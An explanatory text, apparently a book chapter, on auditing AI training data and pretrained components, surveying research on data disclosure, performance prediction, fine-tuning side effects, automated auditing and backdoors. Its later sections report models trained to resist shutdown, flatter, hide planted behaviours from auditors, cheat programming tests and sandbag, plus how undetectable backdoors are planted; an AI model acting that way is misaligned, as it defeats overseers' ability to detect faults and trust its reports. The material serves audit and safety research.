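Language models need a different sort of label audit. In the first stage of training, the "right answer" is the next token of the text, so there is no separate label to check. Later, developers often train the model on people's ratings of its answers. The auditor then needs the instructions the raters received and a sample of their judgements. If the instructions reward confident answers over correct ones, the labels will be bad even if every rater follows the instructions faithfully.

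### Copies, overlap and tampering

For this step the auditor needs the files themselves and, for the overlap check, the test set. A program computes a *hash* of each file, a short code derived from its contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so one pass through the collection finds every exact copy. A resized X-ray or a lightly edited article has a different hash from the original, so programs find these by comparing parts of images or short runs of words. A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, too many to compare one by one, so programs first group documents that share fragments and compare only within the groups. The audit produces a list of copies, which the developer can delete, and a list of test cases that also appear in the training data.

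Copies matter most when one is in the training set and another is in the test set. Different images of the same patient can cause the same problem. The American hospital in the COVID-19 study supplied 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 each. If a developer assigned these images to the two sets at random, many patients would have images in both, and the model could gain accuracy on the test by recognising them. DeGrave and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's images in the same set, which is possible only if the files identify the patient. A developer with the data can check for overlap directly, whereas outsiders have to use the unreliable contamination detectors described earlier.

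Tampering is harder to find because an attacker tries to make the changes look ordinary. If someone has planted 250 documents in a collection of 100 million, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including any of them. Hashes help if the supplier recorded them when it assembled the collection, since any later change to a file will alter its hash. They protect collections that developers download as lists of web addresses, where a site's owner can replace an image after the list is published, but they can't detect material that was harmful from the start.

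### Recording the result

Computer scientists borrowed the *datasheet* from electronics, where manufacturers supply one with each component. A datasheet for a data set answers standard questions: why the data was collected, what each example contains, who is missing, how people chose the labels, how the data was processed, and which uses are unsuitable. A *data card* is a similar but usually shorter summary for readers outside the team. Writing a datasheet takes little work if auditors have already answered these questions, but keeping it accurate takes more, because developers add, filter and relabel data, and the datasheet must identify the version it describes.

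A datasheet is evidence only if its contents are true and specific. The description "Chest X-rays from diverse hospitals" would fit either pair of collections in the COVID-19 study, but it would not reveal the fault that a table of sources and labels would show.

### What buyers and outsiders can see

Access to the data depends on who is auditing. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own staff can usually inspect its training data, outside auditors working under an agreement mostly assess documents and test procedures, and independent researchers can only try inputs and observe outputs. Most buyers have to rely on what the seller tells them about the data.

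*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) examined how much AI sellers tell American local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public bodies, asks sellers to complete an "AI FactSheet" with 23 open questions. Two researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3 for how much they revealed, and interviewed 19 sellers and public officials.

On training data, 22 of the 39 FactSheets received the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One seller wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Even the answers with middle scores rarely explained how the seller had obtained the data or whom the data represented. No answer on performance metrics earned the top score, which required both results and an account of the testing method. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no results, although 18 of them named a measure. One of the better answers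 reported a precision of 79.5 per cent against a target of 90, but did not explain the test. Sellers were more forthcoming about what their products were for, with 16 top scores.

These sellers chose to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure, so other sellers may reveal less. Their interviews suggest that some left gaps because they feared competitors would obtain their answers through public-records laws, and others because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to treat a FactSheet as the start of a conversation and to get evidence of quality from audits, pilots and tests.

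According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the companies that make those underlying models usually limit what they share about how they acquire and process training data, which makes it harder for auditors to assess how the data affects safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on their disclosure of 100 items of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, although part of the drop may be due to changes to the index, since 55 items were new and others had become stricter.

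Of the 100 items, 34 concern what goes into a model, mainly training data and computing power. Developers disclosed about nine of these on average. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each disclosed at most three, and Mistral and Midjourney disclosed none. IBM disclosed all 34, so secrecy is at least partly a choice. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition encourage secrecy. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

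California and the European Union have made disclosure mandatory, but outsiders still need a way to check what developers disclose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of the data from access to them. Access might mean asking whether a particular document is in the training set, seeing samples, or seeing everything. An outsider with a sample can try to test whether the developer used it, but finding data the developer did not disclose is much harder, because the outsider must first guess what to look for. Some facts, such as what the developer paid the people who labelled the data, leave no trace in the model, so questioning it cannot reveal them.

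The two medical cases suggest that when a hospital cannot see the images, it should ask for a count of X-rays by source and label, and a written definition of a positive case. Both would fit on one page and expose no patient's record, and a seller who cannot produce them has probably never made the checks. But the seller can describe only the X-rays it collected, and may know nothing about the pictures used to train the other firm's image-recognition model.

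## How well training data predict performance

An audit can establish where training data came from, whom they cover and what their labels record. To support a performance claim, the auditor would also have to predict from the data how well the trained model will work. Researchers have tested such predictions mostly on language models, by training many of them on different collections of text and comparing the results with what people or programs had predicted. People who only read the data have predicted poorly. Developers predict better by training small models on the data and testing them, but this relies on the models' outputs rather than on inspection of the data alone.

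### Judging quality by reading

Web text ranges from textbooks to spam, so developers of language models use a *filter*, a program that scores each document and keeps those with the highest scores. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared filters by training a model on the text each one kept. They used the same training recipe every time, so that differences between the models came from the data. They also asked whether people could pick out the best text by reading it.

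Sixteen graduate students and professors of AI judged 499 web documents that had already passed simple checks for spam and copies. Their instructions described what makes a document useful for training, gave examples, and encouraged them to look at the tests the model would take. Three people judged each document, and the majority decided its label. The judges agreed 71 per cent of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

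Li and colleagues then measured how well each filter's scores separated documents that people called good from those they called bad, and found that this did not predict how good a model the filter would produce. The filter that agreed most with people, with an AUC of about 0.82, used a language model to judge whether each document was helpful. A model trained on the documents it chose scored 28.5 on a combined scale for 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Several simpler filters, which look only at words and pairs of words, produced models that scored above 31. The best and worst of these simple filters agreed with people about equally, with AUCs near 0.73.

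Common ideas about good sources did not help much in predicting performance either. Researchers trained simple filters on examples of good text. A model with 7 billion weights scored 35.7 when the filter's examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they came from answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources to the best web collection lowered a smaller model's score from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same addition helped models trained on weaker collections.

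Even an obvious fault in training data, such as many near-copies, could mislead an auditor about how well a model will perform. One standard program for finding near-copies would have removed 85 per cent of the documents in a finished training collection, yet a model trained mainly on that collection beat the other models of its size built from public data.

The experiment had few judges, and they rated documents one at a time. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose too narrow a range of text. If so, a document's value depends on what else is in the collection, and nobody can judge that from the document alone.

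Later work helps to explain why filters improve models at all. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied filters that learn to distinguish a small reference set of good text from ordinary web text. An ideal filter of this kind gives a document x the score

score(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of such a document in the reference set and q(x) is its probability on the web. A document scores highly only if it is much more common in the reference set than on the web. The filter therefore rejects text that is typical of the web, even if the reference set contains some of it too.

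Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on text filtered for its resemblance to a reference set. As the filtering became stricter, the models generally answered more school science questions correctly. But with every reference set except one, beyond a certain point stricter filtering made the models worse at predicting the text of the reference set itself. With two of the sets, strict filtering left a model worse at this than one trained on unfiltered text. That should not happen if filters worked by finding text like the reference set, and the researchers conclude that the filters work mainly by removing noise. A seller who calls its data "high quality" because a filter chose text resembling an encyclopaedia has therefore given the buyer little reason to expect a better model.

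### Effects outside the subject of the data

Training data can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the data never mention. After the first stage of training, developers usually *fine-tune* a language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier cases. Fine-tuning on computer code with security holes made models misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Fine-tuning on outdated names of birds made a model talk as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The problem has also occurred in a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which became less honest because of a set of business exercises in its training data.

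Such effects are possible because a model uses the same weights for every subject. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to write insecure code, and one way it can do this is by shifting the model towards imitating the kind of writer who would produce such code, perhaps a careless or malicious one. The model may then imitate the same writer when someone asks for advice about money. This is only one theory, and others attribute the effects to ordinary learning from the data or to the geometry of the model's internal signals. Researchers had only dozens of known cases to test these theories on.

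Ye and colleagues produced thousands more by automatic search. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting being shut down, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed, and looked for data sets that would cause them without appearing likely to. In one of their four methods, a language model wrote descriptions of possible data sets, and another program turned each description into about 150 questions and answers. They fine-tuned a small model on each data set and measured how often it showed the behaviour. The search kept the descriptions whose data sets caused the behaviour, looked ordinary and were hard for other models to link to the behaviour. It then altered those descriptions slightly and repeated the process.

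The four methods produced 9,119 candidates. A stronger model re-checked the answers and confirmed the effect for 6,575 candidates. One data set consisted of everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, but the model fine-tuned on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five other models on the data sets, and 72 per cent of the sets had the same effect on all five, so the effects did not depend only on quirks of the small model.

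Machine-learning researchers then tried to predict the effects of 64 of the data sets. Each participant read nine data sets and chose which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. They saw ten examples from a data set at first and could open all 150. Twenty-one people passed an attention check, in which the data set openly showed the behaviour. On the other data sets, 63 per cent of their answers named a behaviour that the data set did cause. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most of the data sets caused several of the eight behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 per cent of the time.

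GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. The model often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the data sets caused. Anyone who always gave that answer would have been right more often than the researchers. The model still found signs in the data that people missed. Ye and colleagues had originally planned to count only the behaviour for which they had built each data set. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 57 per cent of cases and the researchers in 21 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

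These results show that data can look harmless to experts and still change how a model behaves, so an auditor who reads a data set and finds nothing wrong can't promise that the model will behave well. The results don't show how often ordinary training data have hidden effects, or how well experts would predict the effects of a typical data set. Ye and colleagues searched for data that would surprise a reader, so we should expect readers to do badly. The data sets are also artificial and tiny by commercial standards, and many of the effects were modest.

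### Forecasts by machine

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could give a useful warning of misconduct before training. The test had over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning data sets and 16 kinds of misconduct, such as flattery or deception. For each question, the program was given a model, a data set and a kind of misconduct, and had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning would make the misconduct substantially more common. Chen and colleagues had planted faults in some of the data sets, and others were harmless.

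To find out which kinds of misconduct emerged, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind. Each question had four choices, one of them bad. In a question about flattery, for instance, a user proposes putting all their savings into risky investments, and the bad choice praises the plan. The researchers counted a kind of misconduct as having emerged if the model chose bad answers significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning had caused.

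They scored forecasts by the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC used for the sepsis model. The curve plots the share of real cases that raise an alarm against the share of other cases that do, at every possible alarm threshold. Here, the area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which misconduct emerged received a higher forecast than one in which it did not, so random guessing would again give 0.5.

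Chen and colleagues first showed 17 leading language models a sample of 100 training examples and asked for a probability. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. A model asked to predict how training would affect it had an AUROC of 0.45.

A forecaster that combined four signals did much better, at 0.80. The first signal was a score for how consistently the data encouraged the misconduct in question. To produce it, a language model searched the data set, read 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and wrote a report on any harmful patterns, which another step used to calculate the score. The second signal was the highest such score for any kind of misconduct, since data that strongly encourage one kind tend to lead to others. The other two signals were how often the misconduct in question had emerged in earlier experiments and how often the model chose bad answers before fine-tuning. A simple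 statistical formula turned the four numbers into a probability.

This is the best evidence that reading the data can help predict how a model will behave. The choice of data set mattered more than the choice of model or the type of misconduct tested, and the formula relied almost entirely on the second signal, which came from the data. The forecaster also did well on stronger models and on data sets that were not used to fit the formula.

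But the formula could turn those readings into probabilities only because Chen and colleagues had already fine-tuned and tested 12 other models and fitted the formula to the results. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four signals without the formula, it ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785, but its probabilities were poor, with an average squared error of 0.206. The formula's error was 0.134. Misconduct emerged in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so predicting 22 per cent every time would have given an error of about 0.17.

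A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80 is also too inaccurate to replace testing after training. On a set of cases in which misconduct emerged half the time, it was right in 70 per cent of cases. The multiple-choice questions are also only a stand-in for how a model behaves in conversation. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real collection of training conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples generally chose fewer bad answers, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

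Another approach is to examine how a model responds internally to the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used data sets that gave a model preferences for things the data never mentioned, such as pandas. Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data found any sign of these preferences. Before fine-tuning the model, the researchers ran the examples through it, averaged the internal signals they produced, and added that average to the model's signals while it answered questions about its favourites. The table gives the share of answers that named each favourite.

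| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, but an auditor who didn't know the outcome could not tell which strength was best.

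### The same data can produce different models

Training data also do not fully determine the model, so even someone who understood the data perfectly could not fully predict its performance. Training begins with random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the *seed* sets both, and developers usually choose it arbitrarily. Different seeds can produce models that behave differently.

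*Underspecification* occurs when the same data and training recipe can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test but differ in other ways. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same images, changing only the random seed. Each copy classified about 75.9 per cent of the standard ImageNet test images correctly. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which check behaviour under particular difficult conditions, using images with blur, coarse pixels or altered contrast. The models' scores varied far more on some of these tests than on the standard images, and a model's score on one kind of damaged image was a poor guide to its score on another.

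*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plain-language account by two of the researchers, describes medical examples. Models that looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina did about equally well on ordinary test images, but differed more than expected on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Models that identified skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types varied with the seed. More data did not remove the problem, as the researchers found a similar pattern in a model first trained on 300 million images, even when they changed the seed only for fine-tuning.

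This limits what input audits can show. The fifty classifiers had identical training data, so an auditor could have inspected every image and still not known which classifier would cope with blur. The auditor could have noticed that the retinal images came from too few types of camera, and warned that performance on a new type was uncertain. But the audit could not have shown whether the particular model on sale would do well or badly on a new type.

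A held-out test drawn from the same source as the training data has the same gaps, so all fifty classifiers would have passed or failed it together. Telling them apart requires testing the finished models under the conditions that matter, such as with the hospital's own camera. D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers specify stress tests for any model they intend for real use, though someone must still identify the right conditions to test.

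Even if the seller retrains the pneumonia classifier on the same X-rays and changes only the random seed, the hospital should test it again. Fine-tuning on text can be just as unpredictable. When Ye and colleagues repeated their training, some of the data sets they had found did not produce the same effects.

### Training small models to find out

Developers rarely choose between data sets by reading them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that there is "little theoretical guidance or human intuition" for these choices, so developers test the data by training models on them. Because training a full-sized model on every candidate data set would cost too much, they train small models, compare their scores, and assume that the best data for a small model will also be best for a large one. This practice is the strongest challenge to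 the view that training data reveal little about performance.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models correctly predict which training data will produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Models with 150 million weights predicted the better collection in about 80 per cent of the pairs. Each of these small models needed about 2 per cent of the computing power of a large one, so testing all 25 collections took about half the computing power of training a single large model.

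A more elaborate method fits a *scaling law*, a curve that relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. One version in *DataDecide* has two steps:

loss = A / Cᵅ + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b.

C is computing power, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text. E is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used. The developer trains models of several sizes on the same data, finds the values of the other letters that best fit the results, and uses the resulting curve to predict a large model's accuracy. In principle, this can reveal that one data set is better for small models and another for large ones, which a comparison at a single size cannot. But none of the eight versions of this method that Magnusson and colleagues tried chose data sets better than the simple ranking did with the same amount of computing.

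How well small models predicted results depended heavily on the test. Very small models could predict results on an easy set of science questions, but results on some other tests were hard to predict with models of any size. Small models also failed almost every programming task, so their accuracy did not distinguish good data from bad. Magnusson and colleagues then used the probability that the small models gave to the correct solution. This correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80 per cent of pairs on two programming tests, but it did not work for mathematics.

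Some other comparisons have had better results. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data. They found that the scores of models with 7 billion weights had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with about 400 million weights, and 0.98 with those of models with 2.8 billion.

Small experiments can also mislead. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a slight change in the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, could reverse the ranking of two data sets. For a single step with learning rate η (eta), the change in loss on the test text is roughly

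change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²c,

where a measures how well the step suits the test text and c how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose one data set has a = 2 and c = 6, and another has a = 1.5 and c = 0. With η = 0.1, the first lowers the loss by 0.17 and the second by 0.15. With η = 0.3, the first lowers it by 0.33 and the second by 0.45, so the second now looks better.

When the learning rate η is very small, the second term hardly matters, so the researchers suggest training the small models with a much lower learning rate than usual. Across 23 data sets, this raised the rank correlation between a model with 125 million weights and a carefully tuned model with 1 billion to above 0.95.

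*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes a different problem, which arises when data are scarce. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of medical text and wants medical text to make up a tenth of the training data. In a full run of 100 billion tokens, the model will train on all the medical text ten times. In a trial run of 5 billion tokens, it will train on only half of that text, once. The trial can't show whether a tenth pass still improves the model, so it may favour the wrong share of medical text. Making the trial repeat the text as often as the full run largely solved the problem.

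Nobody has published such a careful check at the size of today's leading models. *DataDecide* tested models with up to 1 billion weights. The models in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) had at most about 900 million, and the paper's predictions for the largest were imperfect. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), notes that one popular method assumes the ranking of data mixtures stays largely the same as models grow.

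Small models may also help predict bad behaviour in larger ones. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, 82 per cent of the data sets that changed the behaviour of a model with 1.7 billion weights had the same effect on a model with 14 billion. But that figure leaves out any data that would affect only the larger model. In the forecasting experiment, language models that were given information on how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data still made worse forecasts than the four-signal formula.

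All these methods work by training a model on the data and testing its outputs, so they share the weaknesses of output tests. For example, training a small model to predict the cost of patients' care, and scoring it on how well it predicted cost, would not have revealed that cost was the wrong label. The methods also require the training data, which few buyers can get, and they mostly show which of two data sets is better, not how often the finished system will err. A seller could use them to choose between two collections of X-rays, but the hospital has the finished classifier and can test that instead.

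## What an audit of pretrained components can find

The seller of the pneumonia classifier built it on another firm's image-recognition model. Many developers do this because training a large model from scratch takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The hospital therefore relies partly on the work of a company it has no contract with. A component audit establishes which model the seller used, where it came from and what faults it has.

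Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, argues that a fine-tuned language model keeps most of its base model's knowledge, any text the base memorised, and its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Câmara, who founded a company that develops language models, counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With a commercial tokenizer from 2024, the Amharic version needed 6.8 times as many tokens as the English one. Fine-tuning a model with this tokenizer on Amharic text would not reduce the number of tokens that Amharic needs.

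### A fault that survived adaptation

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues measured an inherited fault in a medical classifier. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons.

The team recreated the situation of developers early in the COVID-19 pandemic, who had few X-rays of the disease. They trained a small classifier on the outputs of PubMedCLIP, a public model pretrained on medical images. Their data combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays, some positive and some negative, from a collection on GitHub. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6 per cent. It classified every NIH image correctly but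 wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the negative GitHub images as COVID-19.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP by itself. This kind of model turns each image into a list of numbers and treats images with similar lists as similar. The researchers traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 images to specific pixels and found that it came from written annotations on the X-rays. Developers train such models to match images with text, which rewards the models for reading any writing in the image. A classifier that relied on writing would struggle to separate the GitHub collection's positive images from its negative ones.

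The training data may be part of the cause, since every NIH image was negative, so a model could learn the same shortcut that DeGrave and colleagues found. But CLIP, a general-purpose model trained in the same way, also relied on text. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent when the researchers added a logo to every image.

The pixel analysis needed neither diagnoses nor any record of where the images came from. An auditor could have done it before anyone built the classifier, and the finding would have applied to every other product based on PubMedCLIP.

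### Identifying the component

An auditor has to know exactly which model is in the product, because developers release many versions under similar names. A *bill of materials*, which lists a system's parts and their origins, can record this. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published voluntary guidance on the minimum that a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. For each model, it should give the name, version, producer, training methods, known limitations and any earlier model it was fine-tuned from. It should also give a hash of the model's files, so that a buyer can check that their copy matches the listed model. The agencies warn that the list alone is not enough to secure the supply chain, and recommend connecting it to tools that look for known vulnerabilities.

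A hash can show that two files are the same, but anyone could have written the list of hashes. *Model signing* shows who wrote the list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model and signs the whole list with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the expected publisher released these files and nobody has altered them since. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025.

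A bad model can have a valid signature. Google (2023) acknowledges that signing leaves questions about a model open, and proposes adding a signed record from the platform that built the model, listing everything that went into the build. With this record, the hospital could learn how the other firm made its model as well as who released it.

Most published models come with much less. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to produce bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a popular public library of models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had all the fields that the format requires, but the information an auditor needs on limitations and responsible use was often sparse or missing.

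Documentation often doesn't say which model a product was built from. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6 per cent of 1.92 million Hugging Face models named a base model and 7.1 per cent named their training data sets. Some of the others had no base model. But in a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40 per cent of people who publish models and 45 per cent of those who use them said undocumented base models made it hard to trace a model's origins. Respondents who checked a base model relied on its description and its maker's reputation instead of examining the model itself.

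### What each level of access permits

Once the auditor has identified the pretrained model, they read its documentation, test it separately from the finished product and, if possible, inspect its weights and internal signals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access that determine how much of this an auditor can do.

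| Access | What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, and searches for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | More efficient searches guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, internal signals and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, and further training to expose dormant abilities |
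| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Checks of data and methods, and tracing faults to their causes |

The first three levels of access are cumulative, but outside-the-box access is separate. A firm that downloads a public model has all its weights but may know nothing about its training data. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any procedure on a model but can't copy its weights, which would address a common commercial objection to white-box audits.

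They argue that queries alone are too weak because a model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors find only the faults they think to look for. Queries to a finished product also can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a filter blocks the model's dangerous answers, the auditor won't learn that a customer with a different filter might see them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong for language models that recognise tests, but auditors still need access because no document about a model can replace running it. The two papers are compatible, because access can be necessary without being sufficient.

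In practice, outsiders can rarely do more than query a model. Brundage and colleagues report that access to the internals, code and training data of the most advanced models is highly limited and depends on the developer's consent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes matching access to risk under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large increase in ability would call for partial access to internals and substantial information.

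### AuditBench

More access helps auditors only if they have tools that can use it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tested this by planting faults in language models and measuring how often an automated auditor found them.

The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, and chose 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and inventing citations on AI safety. They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained the models not to, again by two methods, one of which also explicitly penalised disclosure. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

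The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the suspect model and use one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools all worked by getting the model to produce text outside its usual role:

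| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The model continues plain text with no conversation around it | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

In all three, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned the results in bulk. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chat. The auditor often failed to use them or used them badly.

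The five tools that read the model's internals were less successful than these tools, which do not. On the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the auditor slightly worse. One tool altered a model's internal signals to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent overall, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they did not have.

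Useful evidence did not always lead the auditor to a correct guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads the model's internal signals detected activity related to programming contests, but the auditor then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

A later method may do a little better. For *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models derived from the same base, then trained a small set of extra weights that makes such models describe what they have learned. Adding these weights to the AuditBench models raised the auditor's success rate to 59 per cent. The paper reports 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but a revised version of *AuditBench* reports 58 per cent for the best earlier tool, so the lead may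 be very small. The method also gives false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of answers from two models that did deliberately underperform, but also in 16 per cent of answers from comparable models that did not.

These results are a poor basis for concluding that a model has no hidden faults. The auditor knew that every model had a planted behaviour and had ten guesses, yet it failed about four times in ten with the best tools. For the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and strongly trained not to confess, no tool in *AuditBench* beat chat by more than about 2 percentage points. The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than faults that arise gradually in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's internal workings.

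### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. An attacker can create one by tampering with the training data or the training process.

Ordinary cases almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so random testing is bad at finding backdoors, just as random sampling is bad at finding planted documents. The test set bound still holds for a model with a backdoor, and the model's error rate on the hospital's ordinary patients may be low. But that error rate is an average over cases that arrive by chance, and an attacker who knows the trigger can choose which cases contain it.

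*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it, and it sells this service to applicants.

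They proved two results about whether the bank could find out. The first applies to any classifier and to an auditor who can only query it. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to the classifier so that no efficient program without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Because no such program can find a difference, the altered version is just as accurate on ordinary cases.

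This proof assumes, as model signing does, that there are digital signatures no efficient program can forge. If that were false, the proof would fail, but an efficient program could also forge the signatures on model files.

The second result is that, for certain training methods, no efficient program can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one, even when the auditor can see everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and interferes only with the random numbers, so an audit of the data would find nothing wrong. The proof assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. For one training method, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another, they involve finding a hidden group of mutually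 connected points in a random network.

The second result covers only two fairly simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The result still means that no one can promise, in general, that a thorough enough inspection will find every backdoor. It doesn't show that today's large models contain backdoors, or that auditors can't find cruder ones.

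Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that backdoors of the first kind can survive further training, so a seller who fine-tunes a compromised model could pass the backdoor on. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. But an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it, and enough noise to stop a determined attacker may ruin the classifier's accuracy.

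The remaining defence is to know who trained the model and how. In principle, a trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure correctly, using random numbers that the buyer supplied or that several parties generated together. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than ordinary training, and it works only if the buyer knows which procedure to ask for. Without a proof, the buyer has to trust the trainer. The trainer's signature on the model files shows whom the buyer is trusting and rules out tampering by anyone who handled the files afterwards.

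So a component's provenance can matter even when testing and inspection have found no fault. How much it matters depends on whether anyone would gain from an attack. The bank has more reason to worry than the hospital, because patients rarely benefit from a wrong diagnosis.

### Sound parts in a faulty whole

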